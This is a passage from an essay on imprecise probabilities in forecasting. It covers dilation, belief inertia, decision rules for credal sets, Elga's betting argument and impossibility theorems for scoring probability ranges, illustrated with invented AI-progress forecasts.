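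White thinks this is wrong for two reasons. First, seeing a sentence you know nothing about seems irrelevant to whether a fair coin landed heads. Second, you knew before the toss what your range would be afterwards. Under the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection* principle, your present opinion should match the opinion you expect to have later. You should therefore have given heads a range of 0 to 1 from the start, which is absurd for a coin you know to be fair.

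Joyce and other defenders of ranges answer that the sentence is relevant. Hearing that the coin matches E gives some evidence for heads to someone who gives E a probability of 0.6, and evidence for tails to someone who gives it 0.2. The report makes no difference only if that probability is exactly 0.5. A forecaster who hasn't chosen among these probabilities hasn't settled whether the report supports heads or tails, and her wider range for heads expresses that.

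They also say that White's two later opinions are different although the ranges are the same. A distribution that gives the proposition a probability of 0.9 gives heads 0.9 if the proposition lands facing up and 0.1 if its negation does. You would swap a bet on heads for an equal bet on the proposition in the first case and on its negation in the second. Each distribution also satisfies Reflection. If it gives the proposition probability p, its expected later probability of heads is half of p plus half of 1 − p, which is 0.5, because the two reports are equally likely.

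The second answer has a drawback. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that Joyce's account leads to inconsistent beliefs when combined with Reflection. On his view, a defender of ranges must either find a good reason to reject Reflection or accept a precise probability in White's case. Applying Reflection to each distribution separately avoids the inconsistency, but it means giving up the idea that the principle applies to the forecaster's overall range.

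Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, blame the most striking examples on bad reasoning or badly built models. They note that a range can't dilate if the forecaster knows that the event is independent of what she will learn. In the friend's game, the coin is independent of E, but heads is not independent of the *report*, except under a distribution with p = 0.5. It is easy to mistake independence from E for independence from the report. Nielsen and Stewart have found counterexamples to Pedersen and Wheeler's general characterisations of when dilation happens, but not to the claim that known independence rules it out, which follows directly from what independence means.

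Dilation looks much less strange when the evidence comes from a source of doubtful reliability. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to the success of a company's latest training run, and someone she barely knows tells her that it succeeded. She thinks people like him are right between 40% and 90% of the time, whichever answer they give. By the same calculation as before, her range becomes 0.4 to 0.9, or 0.1 to 0.6 if he says that the run failed. Few people would find it irrational to be unsure what to think after hearing a rumour. It is more puzzling that she could have predicted her range would widen and might have preferred not to hear the rumour. This becomes a practical problem when she has to make a decision.

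A forecaster could also replace conditioning with another updating rule. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* explores rules that can narrow a range whatever the evidence, and *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) adds degrees of confidence in the distributions. Gong and Meng warn that choosing an updating rule means assuming something about how information came to be missing. A forecaster who picks a rule because it keeps her ranges narrow may have no grounds for that assumption.

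### Belief inertia

A forecaster who starts with the vacuous range has the opposite trouble, because evidence doesn't move her at all. Suppose her range for E is 0 to 1 and she learns of the result that is three times as likely if E is going to happen. A distribution that starts at p ends at

3p / (1 + 2p).

The updated probability is 0 when p is 0, 1 when p is 1, and takes every value in between. For example, the distribution that starts at about 0.036 ends at 0.1. Her range is therefore still 0 to 1. More evidence changes where each distribution ends, but no finite amount narrows the range unless it settles E completely. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

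Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Most people would conclude that the coin is close to fair. But someone who began with every possible opinion about the bias still has a range of 0 to 1 for the next toss. Joyce accepts this result. He thinks a person who knows nothing about the coin also doesn't know how tosses should change her opinion, so she has no basis for learning from them. Walley also regarded the unchanged range as a natural consequence of starting with no information, and thought such models were of little practical use.

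Vallinder objects that inertia can't be confined to odd coins. Joyce's premise is that a credal set should contain every distribution the evidence doesn't exclude, and Vallinder applies it to the opinions a person should have before she has any evidence. At that stage, the only distributions excluded are those that break a few general rules, such as the rule that one's probability should match a known chance. Her range for every uncertain proposition is then vacuous, and stays vacuous until the evidence logically proves the proposition or its negation. She can still say that four heads in a row are more likely than five, but she can't say that a machine that has worked every day for ten years will probably work tomorrow.

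An obvious remedy is to leave out the extreme distributions. Joyce mentions a version of it, without endorsing it, in which every member of the set must start between two limits, such as 0.2 and 0.6, and must not rule out any interval of possible biases. Vallinder proves that this doesn't restore learning, using *beta distributions*, a standard way to describe opinions about an unknown rate of success. A beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, which work like numbers of earlier successes and failures. Its probability of success on the next trial is α / (α + β) at first, and after y successes in n trials it is

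(α + y) / (α + β + n).

If α + β is very large, new trials barely change the distribution's mean. With α + β equal to 290,000, a mean of 0.209 rises only to 0.21 after the 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. The proof shows that a similarly slow-moving distribution exists for every value between the limits. The range can therefore become wider than 0.2 to 0.6 but never narrower.

Vallinder suggests that learning would be possible if the ratio of α to β were kept between 1/m and m, for some fixed number m, but this does not seem to work. It limits only the starting probability, to between 1/(m + 1) and m/(m + 1). The sum α + β can still grow without limit, so his own theorem still applies. To restore learning, the forecaster has to limit the sum.

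### Learning from eight trials

Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* does this by fixing the sum. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the credal set contains every beta distribution in which α + β equals a chosen number s, the model's *strength*. Since α can be anything between 0 and s, the range before any trials is 0 to 1. After y successes in n trials, it runs from

y / (n + s) to (y + s) / (n + s).

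The strength works like a number of imaginary extra trials. The lower bound counts them all as failures and the upper bound counts them all as successes. (The name comes from the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes.)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster of E finds eight earlier tests of similar difficulty, and that AI systems passed two of them within the same length of time. With a strength of 2, her range is 2/10 to 4/10, or 0.2 to 0.4. If she had found 80 tests with 20 passes, her range would be 0.24 to 0.27. A precise forecaster who began with α = β = 1 would say 0.3 after the eight tests, which is the midpoint of the first range.

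The model avoids inertia, but the forecaster must choose the strength, which her evidence doesn't determine. A strength of 1 gives a range of 0.22 to 0.33 after the eight tests, and a strength of 8 gives 0.125 to 0.625. Vallinder sees this as a general dilemma, because a defender of ranges can avoid widespread inertia only by going beyond the evidence, which is what she accused precise forecasters of doing. He suggests that she could still claim to go less far beyond it than they do. That claim seems fair for the model with a strength of 2, but it is much weaker than the claim that the evidence requires her range.

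The width of the range, s / (n + s), also depends only on the strength and the number of trials. The formula treats E as one more trial of the same kind as the first eight. If the old tests were easier than the new one, or the pace of AI progress has changed since, the range will be too narrow, and the model does not widen it to compensate. For human extinction there are no trials to count, so n is zero and the model gives the vacuous range.

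Another way to avoid inertia is to discard any distribution that gave the evidence a probability below some threshold. Vallinder notes that the order in which a forecaster learns things can then affect her final range. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and a distribution gives A a probability of 0.5, B a probability of 0.2, and B a probability of 0.4 once A is known. She keeps the distribution if she learns A and then B, but discards it if she learns B first. With a high enough threshold, she could discard every distribution she has.

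### Three rules for making a choice

A forecaster with precise probabilities can choose the option with the highest expected value. With a credal set, each option has a range of expected values. These ranges often overlap, so the forecaster needs a further rule for choosing, and three such rules are common.

Under the *worst-case rule*, also called Γ-maximin, she finds each option's lowest expected value over the credal set and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. *E-admissibility*, the central part of Levi's theory of choice, permits an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. *Maximality* permits an option unless some single rival has a higher expected value under every distribution.

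Suppose a government must decide in 2027 whether to set up an inspectorate for advanced AI, and its advisers give E a probability range of 0.2 to 0.6. The payoffs below are invented and measure net benefit to the public. The government's choice doesn't affect whether E happens.

| Option | Payoff if E happens | Payoff if E does not happen | Expected value at 0.2 | Expected value at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
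| Full inspectorate | 100 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Small pilot | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Voluntary code | 50 | 20 | 26 | 38 |
| Wait | 20 | 60 | 52 | 36 |

The worst-case rule selects the pilot, because its lowest expected value is 40, against 36 for waiting, 26 for the code and 20 for the inspectorate. E-admissibility rejects the pilot because it is not the best option at any probability. Waiting is best when the probability of E is below 3/7 (about 0.43), the inspectorate is best above that, and at 3/7 both are worth about 43. Maximality permits the pilot, waiting and the inspectorate. The inspectorate is worth less than the pilot at 0.2 and waiting is worth less than the pilot at 0.6, so neither beats the pilot across the whole range.

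All three rules reject the voluntary code, though it would have a higher value than the pilot if E happened. The code's expected value reaches 40 only when the probability of E is at least two thirds, which is outside the range. If the advisers had given the vacuous range instead, maximality would have permitted every option in the table.

The rationale for rejecting the pilot under E-admissibility is that the government could draw lots instead, with a one in four chance of the inspectorate and a three in four chance of waiting. That would give an average payoff of 40 if E happens and 45 if it doesn't, which is never worse than the pilot. Maximality would also rule out the pilot if this lottery were among the options. But governments don't usually choose laws by lottery, and rejecting the pilot seems wrong for a minister who can't use one.

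Advisers who gave a point forecast of 0.4 would have recommended waiting, which is worth 44 at that probability, but at 0.45 they would have recommended the inspectorate. The range shows that the choice between waiting and the inspectorate depends on a difference in probability too small for the advisers to judge. The range leaves the minister with three options, two or one, depending on which of the three rules is used, so publishing a range without a rule doesn't settle what to do.

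### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule of this kind is acceptable. He imagines offering someone two bets on the same event, one after the other. On bet A she loses $10 if the event occurs and wins $15 otherwise. On bet B she wins $15 if it occurs and loses $10 otherwise. She knows about both offers in advance, she cares only about money, and her opinion about the event won't change between them. If she takes both bets, she wins $15 on one and loses $10 on the other, so she gains $5 whatever happens.

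A forecaster with a single probability p expects 15 − 25p from A and 25p − 10 from B. She accepts A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so she never refuses both.

If her range is instead 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. Each bet has a positive expected value under some distributions and a negative one under others, so if she considers the bets one at a time, E-admissibility and maximality both allow her to refuse A and then refuse B. She ends with nothing, although she could see beforehand that taking both would have earned her $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this, and concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities.

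The width of the range doesn't matter much. The forecaster who gives E a probability of 0.2 to 0.6 would have no reason to refuse bet A at these stakes, because its expected value never falls below zero. But if the prizes were $12 instead of $15, she could refuse both bets and miss a guaranteed $2. Elga says that such a pair of bets exists for anyone with an imprecise probability.

Her prices for buying and selling tickets can still be perfectly coherent, because she misses a sure gain but never faces a sure loss.

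### What the replies cost

Some defenders of ranges accept that she may refuse both bets. Levi thought this followed from having an indeterminate opinion, and he didn't think she had to use the same distribution in both decisions. The statistician Teddy Seidenfeld recalled hearing that General George Marshall called a person a coward for refusing both sides of a similar bet, and Seidenfeld commented that "cowards may be rational". Bradley and Steele's *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) argues that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also point out that his argument would equally show that any two goods can be compared, which few people believe. However, allowing her to refuse both bets means allowing her to give up money she could have had for certain.

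A second reply gives her a fixed rule for turning the range into a single number, such as its midpoint. With a midpoint of 0.45, she accepts both bets. But Elga asks why someone whose evidence is too weak to support a probability of 0.45 should value a ticket that pays $100 at exactly $45. The midpoint rule can also cause worse trouble than the bets did, because it can guarantee a loss. Suppose exactly one of three dates must be right, and she has the vacuous range for each. Each midpoint is 0.5, so she would pay 0.50 for each of three tickets, or 1.50 in total, and receive only 1 back. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) acknowledges a related point by the philosopher Sarah Moss, who showed that a person can follow the midpoint rule and still bet in a way that fits no precise probability.

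A third possibility is that refusing bet A narrows her range to 0.6–0.8, the part where refusing made sense, and she then accepts B. She would then have changed her mind about the event without learning anything about it. In Elga's example, someone who can't decide whether it will rain would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, and confident of dry weather by putting on a suede jacket.

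She could instead judge whole sequences of choices. Taking both bets earns $5 more than refusing both under every distribution, so maximality rules out refusing both when applied to complete plans. She may refuse A, but then she must accept B. Elga replies that refusing A changes nothing she cares about. When B arrives, its possible gains and losses are the same as if she had never been offered A, and in that case she could have refused B. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more convincing than a superstition. Some theorists argue that people should keep to their plans because those who do fare better over time. A forecaster who judges whole sequences must accept that past decisions can bind her even when she would lose nothing by breaking them.

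Elga corrected his paper in response to the last reply. He had claimed that the worst-case rule also lets her refuse both bets, which is true if she considers each one alone. But if she thinks ahead, she can see that after accepting A she will accept B too, because holding both guarantees $5, while holding only A could have an expected value of −$5. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B and end with nothing. The rule therefore requires her to accept A and then B. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich made this point, as did Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and Elga agrees that his argument does not refute the rule.

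He adds that the worst-case rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. In the example of the friend with the coin, suppose the forecaster can choose between $45 for certain and a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. Before the friend says anything, the ticket is worth $50 under every distribution, so she takes it. Its worst-case value falls to $20 if the friend reports a match and to $40 if he reports a mismatch, so she will take the $45 either way. She can predict this, so she should be willing to pay the friend up to $5 to keep quiet.

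A precise forecaster would never do that, because a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good implies that free information can't lower her expected gain. E-admissibility and maximality don't require the imprecise forecaster to pay. After either report, they permit her to choose either the ticket or the $45. But choosing the $45 means giving up a ticket that she valued at $50 before hearing a report she could have ignored.

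## Can one outcome score a range?

Once we know whether E happened, a point forecast has a definite Brier score. Scoring the range 0.2 to 0.6 first requires a rule for turning its two endpoints and the outcome into a single loss.

### Scoring the better end

The simplest extension of the Brier score counts only the end of the range closer to the outcome, so the range for E gets a penalty of 0.16 or 0.04, depending on the outcome. But the vacuous range, 0 to 1, gets no penalty with either outcome, so every forecaster does best to report it, whatever she believes.

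Scoring a range by its worse end has the opposite effect. The range for E then loses 0.64 or 0.36, depending on whether E happens. Any point forecast inside the range, such as 0.4, loses less in both cases, so nobody would have a reason to report a range.

### Charging for width

A natural fix is to keep scoring the range by its better end but add a penalty for width. Suppose the penalty equals the width, which is 0.4 for E. The range then loses 0.56 if E happens and 0.44 if it doesn't. A point forecast of 0.5 has no width and loses 0.25 either way, so it dominates the range. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) give a similar example in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, where the range 0.25 to 0.75 loses 9/16 and the point forecast 0.5 loses 1/4.

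A smaller penalty on width instead encourages forecasters to claim more ignorance than they have. If the penalty is a tenth of the width, the range for E loses 0.20 if E happens and 0.08 if it doesn't. The wider range 0 to 0.7 dominates it, losing 0.16 and 0.07 respectively.

It may look as if some charge in between would be right, but none is. Let the charge be c times the width. If c is below 0.5, a forecaster who is sure that the probability is exactly 0.5 should report the range from c to 1 − c. The better end of that range is always c away from the outcome, and its width is 1 − 2c, so its loss is

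c² + c(1 − 2c) = c(1 − c),

which is less than the 0.25 she would lose by being honest. At c = 0.1 she reports 0.1 to 0.9 and loses 0.09. If c is 0.5 or more, every range has some point forecast that dominates it. At c = 0.5, for example, the range for E loses 0.36 or 0.24, while the point forecast 0.45 loses about 0.30 or 0.20. Any charge low enough to leave room for ranges therefore also rewards some precise forecasters for pretending to be vague.

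### Why no other formula works

Seidenfeld and colleagues state a theorem that no continuous scoring rule is strictly proper for ranges if it gives the loss as a single real number. A rule is continuous if a small change in the report makes only a small change in the loss.

A forecaster with a range has many expected losses for each report, so whether honesty is her only good choice depends on her rule for choosing between options. Seidenfeld and colleagues require only that the rule agree with ordinary expected value when she has a single probability, and that it allow her to choose one report over another if the first does at least as well in both outcomes. The worst-case rule, E-admissibility and maximality all meet these conditions, so switching between them doesn't avoid the theorem.

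The proof begins with point forecasts, because a range whose ends coincide is a point forecast and the rule has to be strictly proper for those too. By a theorem of Schervish, this nearly settles what the losses look like. In the ordinary case, a forecast of x loses

a + ∫ (1 − r) w(r) dr, from x to 1, if the event happens, and

b + ∫ r w(r) dr, from 0 to x, if it does not,

where a and b are constants and w is a positive weight. Setting a and b to 0 and w to 2 gives the Brier score. As x rises from 0 to 1, the loss if the event happens falls steadily and the loss if it doesn't happen rises steadily. On a graph with one loss on each axis, the point forecasts form an unbroken curve.

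A range also receives two losses, one for each outcome, so it has a single position on the same graph. These two losses are not enough to identify the range's two endpoints, because point forecasts already occupy all the useful positions. Seidenfeld and colleagues only sketch this step. One way to complete it is to find the point forecast q that has the same loss as the range if the event happens, then compare their losses if it doesn't.

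- If the range loses more, q does at least as well in both outcomes, so a forecaster who holds the range has no reason to report it.
- If the range loses less, a forecaster whose single probability is q does better by reporting the range, so the rule isn't strictly proper for point forecasts.
- If the losses are equal, the range and q tie in both outcomes, and nothing favours the honest report.

(No such q exists if, when the event happens, the range has a larger loss than a forecast of 0 or a smaller loss than a forecast of 1. In that case, comparing the range with that extreme forecast gives the same result.) The table applies the comparison to six ways of scoring the range for E.

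| Loss for the range 0.2–0.6 | If E happens | If E does not happen | Point forecast with the same loss if E happens | Loss of that point if E does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better end | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Better end plus a tenth of the width | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Midpoint | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Average of the two ends | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Better end plus the width | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
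| Worse end | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The rules in the top two rows are too generous to the range, because someone with a precise probability of 0.60 or 0.55 would do better under them to report 0.2 to 0.6. The rules in the bottom three rows are too harsh. Scoring the midpoint avoids both problems, but it gives the range the same score as a point forecast of 0.4.

### Losing the point forecasts

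The proof relies heavily on expected value, which many people reject as a guide to choice. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove a version that doesn't need it. They make two assumptions instead. The first, strict immodesty, is that a rational person regards her own opinion, and no other, as rational from her point of view. The second is that if she regards one opinion as rational, she must also regard as rational any opinion that is at least as accurate no matter what turns out to be true.

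Under these assumptions, two different ranges for E can never have the same loss if E happens. If they did, one of them would do at least as well as the other if E didn't happen. Anyone holding the other range would then have to count the first as rational too, which strict immodesty forbids. The loss if E happens is therefore a single number that has to identify both endpoints of the range.

No continuous rule that scores a range on one outcome can always give forecasters a reason to report their honest range. Suppose the loss is the squared error of the endpoint nearer the outcome, plus a tenth of the range's width. If E happens, the ranges 0.1–0.5, 0.2–0.6 and 0.3–0.7 lose 0.29, 0.20 and 0.13. Gradually raising the upper end of the first range to 0.7, and then the lower end to 0.3, turns it into the third without passing through the second. The loss if E happens changes continuously from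 0.29 to 0.13 along the way, so some other range must also lose 0.20. That range is about 0.1–0.615, which loses 0.06 if E doesn't happen, while the honest range, 0.2–0.6, loses 0.08. Another continuous rule would have a different matching range, but there would always be one, because the two endpoints can be moved so as to avoid any particular range, while a loss that changes continuously must take every value between its start and its end.

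Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler also apply this reasoning to sets of probabilities with gaps, such as the opinion that a coin lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time. It also applies to Dempster–Shafer belief functions, another way of representing partial ignorance, and to the non-probabilistic ranking functions that Raidl and Spohn defend. With more advanced topology, it extends to any finite number of events.

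Allowing infinite losses, perhaps for the vacuous range, does not avoid this result, because the proof already permits them. Allowing a few jumps in the loss does not avoid it either. A jump might make sense where a range shrinks to a point, for instance, because the forecaster's evidence has presumably become much better, but Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that the loss would have to be discontinuous somewhere in every region of the space of ranges, however small. Moving an endpoint from 0.2 to 0.2001 could then change the loss drastically, and no forecaster could take such a loss seriously as a measure of how well she did.

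### Honesty under every distribution

Singh and colleagues start from a more demanding definition and reach a harsher conclusion. They call a scoring rule proper if the honest report does at least as well as any other under *every* distribution in the forecaster's credal set, and strictly proper if the honest report also does better under at least one of them.

The proof compares two forecasters. One has the vacuous range, so her credal set contains every distribution, and her honest report must do at least as well as any point forecast under each of them. The other has a single probability p, and his honest report must do at least as well as the vacuous range under p. Both conditions hold only if the two reports have the same expected loss under p, and this must be true for every p.

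If point forecasts are scored with the Brier score, the vacuous range's expected loss cannot match an honest precise forecaster's at every probability p. The precise forecaster expects to lose p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and 0.25 when p is 0.5. The vacuous range has one fixed loss for each outcome, so its expected loss changes with p in a straight line. If that line is 0 at both ends, it is also 0 in the middle. The two can agree everywhere only if the precise forecaster's expected loss is also a straight line, which means giving every forecast the same two losses. Singh and colleagues conclude that a proper rule must be constant, although a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 could still lose extra when it is wrong.

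This definition is hard to satisfy. Under the midpoint rule, the forecaster of E is scored as if she had reported 0.4. Under the distribution in her set that gives E a probability of 0.2, her expected loss is 0.20, but reporting 0.2 would reduce it to 0.16. This alone makes the midpoint rule improper in Singh and colleagues' sense, even though no other report beats the honest one under every distribution in her credal set. Their theorem is best read as showing that a score alone can't settle what a forecaster should report if she will act only when all her distributions agree.

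### Settling for a tie

A scorer could require only that the honest range be among the reports a forecaster has reason to make. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler call this mild immodesty and think rationality requires nothing more. They point out that strict immodesty demands that someone who believes to degree 0.9 that it will rain regard a neighbour's 0.901 as irrational.

On its own, mild immodesty is too easy to satisfy. A rule that gives every forecast a loss of 7, whatever happens, passes. They therefore add three conditions:

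- If every probability in one set is closer to the truth than every probability in another, the closer set must lose less.
- Adding probabilities that are further from the truth than all those already in the set can't reduce the loss. (They name this after the statistician Leonard Savage's remark about omelettes, which a bad egg can't improve.)
- Adding probabilities that are closer to the truth can't increase the loss.

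All three sound reasonable, but together with continuity, mild immodesty and a ban on dominated opinions, they force every acceptable rule for a single event to score a range as if it were one point forecast somewhere inside it. The table shows why the range's scores must lie on the curve of point forecasts. If they fall on the harsh side, some point forecast beats the range, and if they fall on the generous side, the range beats point forecasts that someone could honestly hold.

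The midpoint is one of infinitely many points that a rule could score, and none of them penalizes a forecaster for misreporting the width of her range. The midpoint rule gives 0.2–0.6, 0.3–0.5 and 0.4 the same loss. It also gives the vacuous range, 0–1, the same loss as a forecast of 0.5. If the forecaster of E counts a report as acceptable whenever it is best under some distribution in her set, she may report any range with a midpoint between 0.2 and 0.6, including 0.5–0.7. Readers of a forecasting site that used this rule couldn't rely on a narrow range as a sign of confidence, because its author would receive the same loss for a wider range with the same midpoint.

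### Does accuracy count against ranges?

So far the scores have served as incentives. Some philosophers also use them to measure how good an opinion is in itself, because they think only accuracy, or closeness to the truth, makes one opinion better than another. For them, the impossibility theorems affect what people should believe as well as what they will report. This is awkward for Joyce, who helped found this approach and also holds that thin evidence calls for ranges.

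Schoenfield argues that accuracy never favours a range over a precise opinion. Berger and Das set out her reasoning in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, using a coin of unknown bias. The accuracy of precise probabilities varies continuously from worst to best, so some precise probability is exactly as accurate as your range if the coin lands heads. If the two differed in accuracy on tails, one would be as good as the other on heads and better on tails. Schoenfield assumes that no coherent opinion, precise or imprecise, can be inferior in that way, so the two must be equally accurate on tails as well. For any range, some precise opinion therefore does just as well, and nobody who cares only about accuracy can be required to hold a range.

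Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb, two philosophers who also judge opinions by accuracy, draw a stronger conclusion. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler report that both said in conversation that they took the theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues as one more reason to reject imprecision altogether. But Schoenfield's argument ends in a tie. If the range 0.2 to 0.6 is exactly as accurate as 0.4 whatever happens, accuracy is no reason to reject either.

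### The mystery dice

Berger and Das try to break the tie. They point out that Schoenfield's result covers only an event and its opposite. They extend it to any number of outcomes by assuming that the accuracy of a set of opinions depends only on the accuracy of the opinion about each outcome. Their example involves two dice, one four-sided and one five-sided, from a factory that can give a die any bias. Someone who knows nothing about her die's bias gives each side the vacuous range.

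By the earlier argument, a vacuous range for one side is as accurate as some point forecast r. The value of r is the same for both dice, because the accuracy of the range for a side doesn't depend on how many other sides there are. Forecasts of r for every side are coherent only if r is 1/4 for the four-sided die and 1/5 for the five-sided die, so at least one of the two sets is incoherent. Some coherent set of point forecasts does at least as well as the incoherent set in every outcome and better in some. If r is 1/4, for example, the five forecasts have a total Brier loss of 0.8125 whichever side comes up, while forecasts of 0.2 for each side lose 0.80. The vacuous ranges are then exactly as accurate as the forecasts of 1/4, so they are also worse than the forecasts of 0.2.

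The argument also applies to dates. Under the midpoint rule, a forecaster who gives the vacuous range to each of E, a first pass in 2029 to 2035, and "later or never" would be scored as if they had said 0.5 three times, for a total loss of 0.75, while forecasts of one third each would lose 0.67. But the coherent ranges for these three dates in the earlier example, 0.2–0.6, 0.1–0.3 and 0.3–0.5, have midpoints of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 1, so no other set of forecasts dominates them. Berger and Das think it highly likely that most imprecise opinions are dominated, but they prove it only for cases like the dice.

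Their weakest assumption seems to be that the accuracy of the separate opinions about each outcome settles the accuracy of the whole set. Two credal sets can give every date the same range even though E is at least as likely as a pass in the next few years in every member of one set but not of the other. Scoring each range separately ignores this difference in what the forecaster believes about the world. Berger and Das discuss a related problem. If heads and tails each range from 0.2 to 0.8 in a credal set, adding an incoherent member that gives both of them 0.8 changes neither the ranges nor the score. They respond with a separate rule that every member of a credal set must be an opinion that some evidence could make rational. This excludes the incoherent member, but it also concedes that the scores for the separate ranges miss something that matters.

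### Accuracy as more than one number

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler report that Joyce responded, in conversation, that only a precise opinion has a single degree of accuracy. An imprecise opinion could have a set of them, one for each probability in its range. If E happens, the losses for probabilities from 0.2 to 0.6 would range from 0.64 down to 0.16, and there would be no further fact about which loss is the real one. In *Philosophical Foundations of Imprecise Probability*, Wheeler (2015) mentions that the philosopher Sturgeon uses the term "character matching" for the underlying idea that an indeterminate opinion is an indeterminate distance from the truth.

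Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that this argument applies to precise opinions too. Someone who strongly believes both that it often rains in Seattle and that Munich is in northern Germany is accurate about the first and badly wrong about the second. To combine these into one number, we have to decide how much each subject matters, which depends on our interests. If the argument holds, precise opinions about several subjects have no single degree of accuracy either, and the accuracy arguments for coherence, including de Finetti's test by scores, lose their basis.

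This objection only partly succeeds. If someone incoherently forecasts 0.6 for E and 0.7 for "not E", forecasts of 0.45 and 0.55 dominate theirs when both count equally. If the forecast for E counts three times as much as the other, 0.45 and 0.55 no longer dominate, but 0.525 and 0.475 do. Which pair dominates depends on the weights, but some pair always does. For ranges, the result depends on how the scorer combines the two ends. The range 0.2 to 0.6 dominates 0.4 when the scorer counts only the better end, but 0.4 dominates the range when the scorer averages the ends. Someone who thinks that no way of combining the ends is privileged can therefore still reject incoherent forecasts without rejecting ranges.

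Berger and Das argue that giving up numerical accuracy scores helps less than it seems. Suppose any two opinions can still be ranked by accuracy, with ties allowed. A forecaster gives the range 0.1 to 0.7 to each of four possible dates, exactly one of which is right. Whichever date that is, she gave it the same range as the three wrong ones, so her accuracy is the same in every case. The same is true of a precise forecaster who says 0.25 for each date. If either opinion were more accurate in one case, it would be more accurate in all of them, and the other would be irrational. For both to be rational, they must tie, so accuracy still can't require the ranges.

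Joyce can avoid even this by saying that the two opinions sometimes can't be compared in accuracy. That seems the natural reply, since it isn't obvious how to compare a set of losses with a single loss that lies among them. But then accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to choose the ranges, as Berger and Das note, so this defence can show at most that accuracy permits them.

### What a range might be for

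Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think the search for such a reason is a mistake, because defenders of ranges never claimed that ranges were more accurate. They compare a historian who knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops with a man who believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. Both are equally accurate about Arthur, but the historian has much better evidence. A range could likewise record how good someone's evidence is. Someone who reports 0.5 for a well-tested coin and 0 to 1 for an unknown one might receive the same score for both, and neither report would be a mistake.

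Berger and Das reply that this works only if the opinions are equally accurate, and that in at least one of their dice cases the vacuous ranges are strictly less accurate. Someone who values both evidence and accuracy would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up in order to match her evidence. Their reply is effective against anyone who judges a set of opinions only by the accuracy of its parts, which is how most philosophers who start from accuracy judge precise opinions.

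A defender of ranges who appeals to evidence can no longer point to better scores, so she has to prove the disputed premise that an opinion should be as unspecific as the evidence behind it. If the premise is right, the forecaster of E may be reasonable in saying 0.2 to 0.6, but the result of the test won't show whether she should have said 0.3 to 0.5. A critic who thinks the forecaster's range was too wide would have to argue from the evidence she had when she gave it.

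## Which scoring methods avoid the impossibility, and at what price?

The impossibility theorems concern scoring rules that assign a single loss to a range and one outcome, and that make the honest range the forecaster's only best report. Five methods avoid the impossibility by dropping some of these requirements. Some change the score, some change what the forecaster reports, and two add a decision-maker who will use the forecast.

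### Two losses in order of priority

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, who proved one of the theorems, also proposed a score that avoids the impossibility. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) describes this score as *lexicographic* and strictly proper for the lower and upper probability of a single event. A lexicographic score consists of two losses in order of priority, and the second matters only when forecasts tie on the first.

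The version below is a reconstruction and may differ from theirs in detail. It assumes that the forecaster follows the worst-case rule. The first loss depends only on her lower bound. If she reports a, she loses (1 − a)² if E happens and a² + 1 if it doesn't. The extra 1 is a surcharge that she can't avoid by changing her report, but it makes "not E" the worse outcome for her. Her expected loss is therefore highest under the distribution that gives E the lowest probability, l. Under that distribution she expects to lose

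l(1 − l) + (a − l)² + (1 − l),

which is smallest when a equals l. So she reports her true lower bound. For the forecaster whose range is 0.2 to 0.6, the worst case is in the fourth column.

| Reported lower bound | Loss if E happens | Loss if E does not happen | Expected loss at 0.2 | Expected loss at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
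| 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The second loss treats the upper bound in the same way, but the extra penalty applies if E happens. The worst distribution is then the one that gives E the highest probability, so she reports 0.6.

Adding the two losses together removes the incentive to report her honest range. One surcharge or the other now applies whatever happens, so the surcharges no longer affect which outcome is worse. Her honest range loses 1.80 if E happens and 1.40 if it doesn't, and its worst expected loss is 1.64. If she reports 0.5 for both bounds, she loses 1.50 either way. Weighting the losses unequally doesn't restore the incentive. If the second counts a tenth as much as the first, her best report is 0.2 for both bounds. She judges the total by one worst distribution, and her best report gives that distribution's probability for both bounds. Keeping the losses separate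 lets her use a different worst distribution for each bound.

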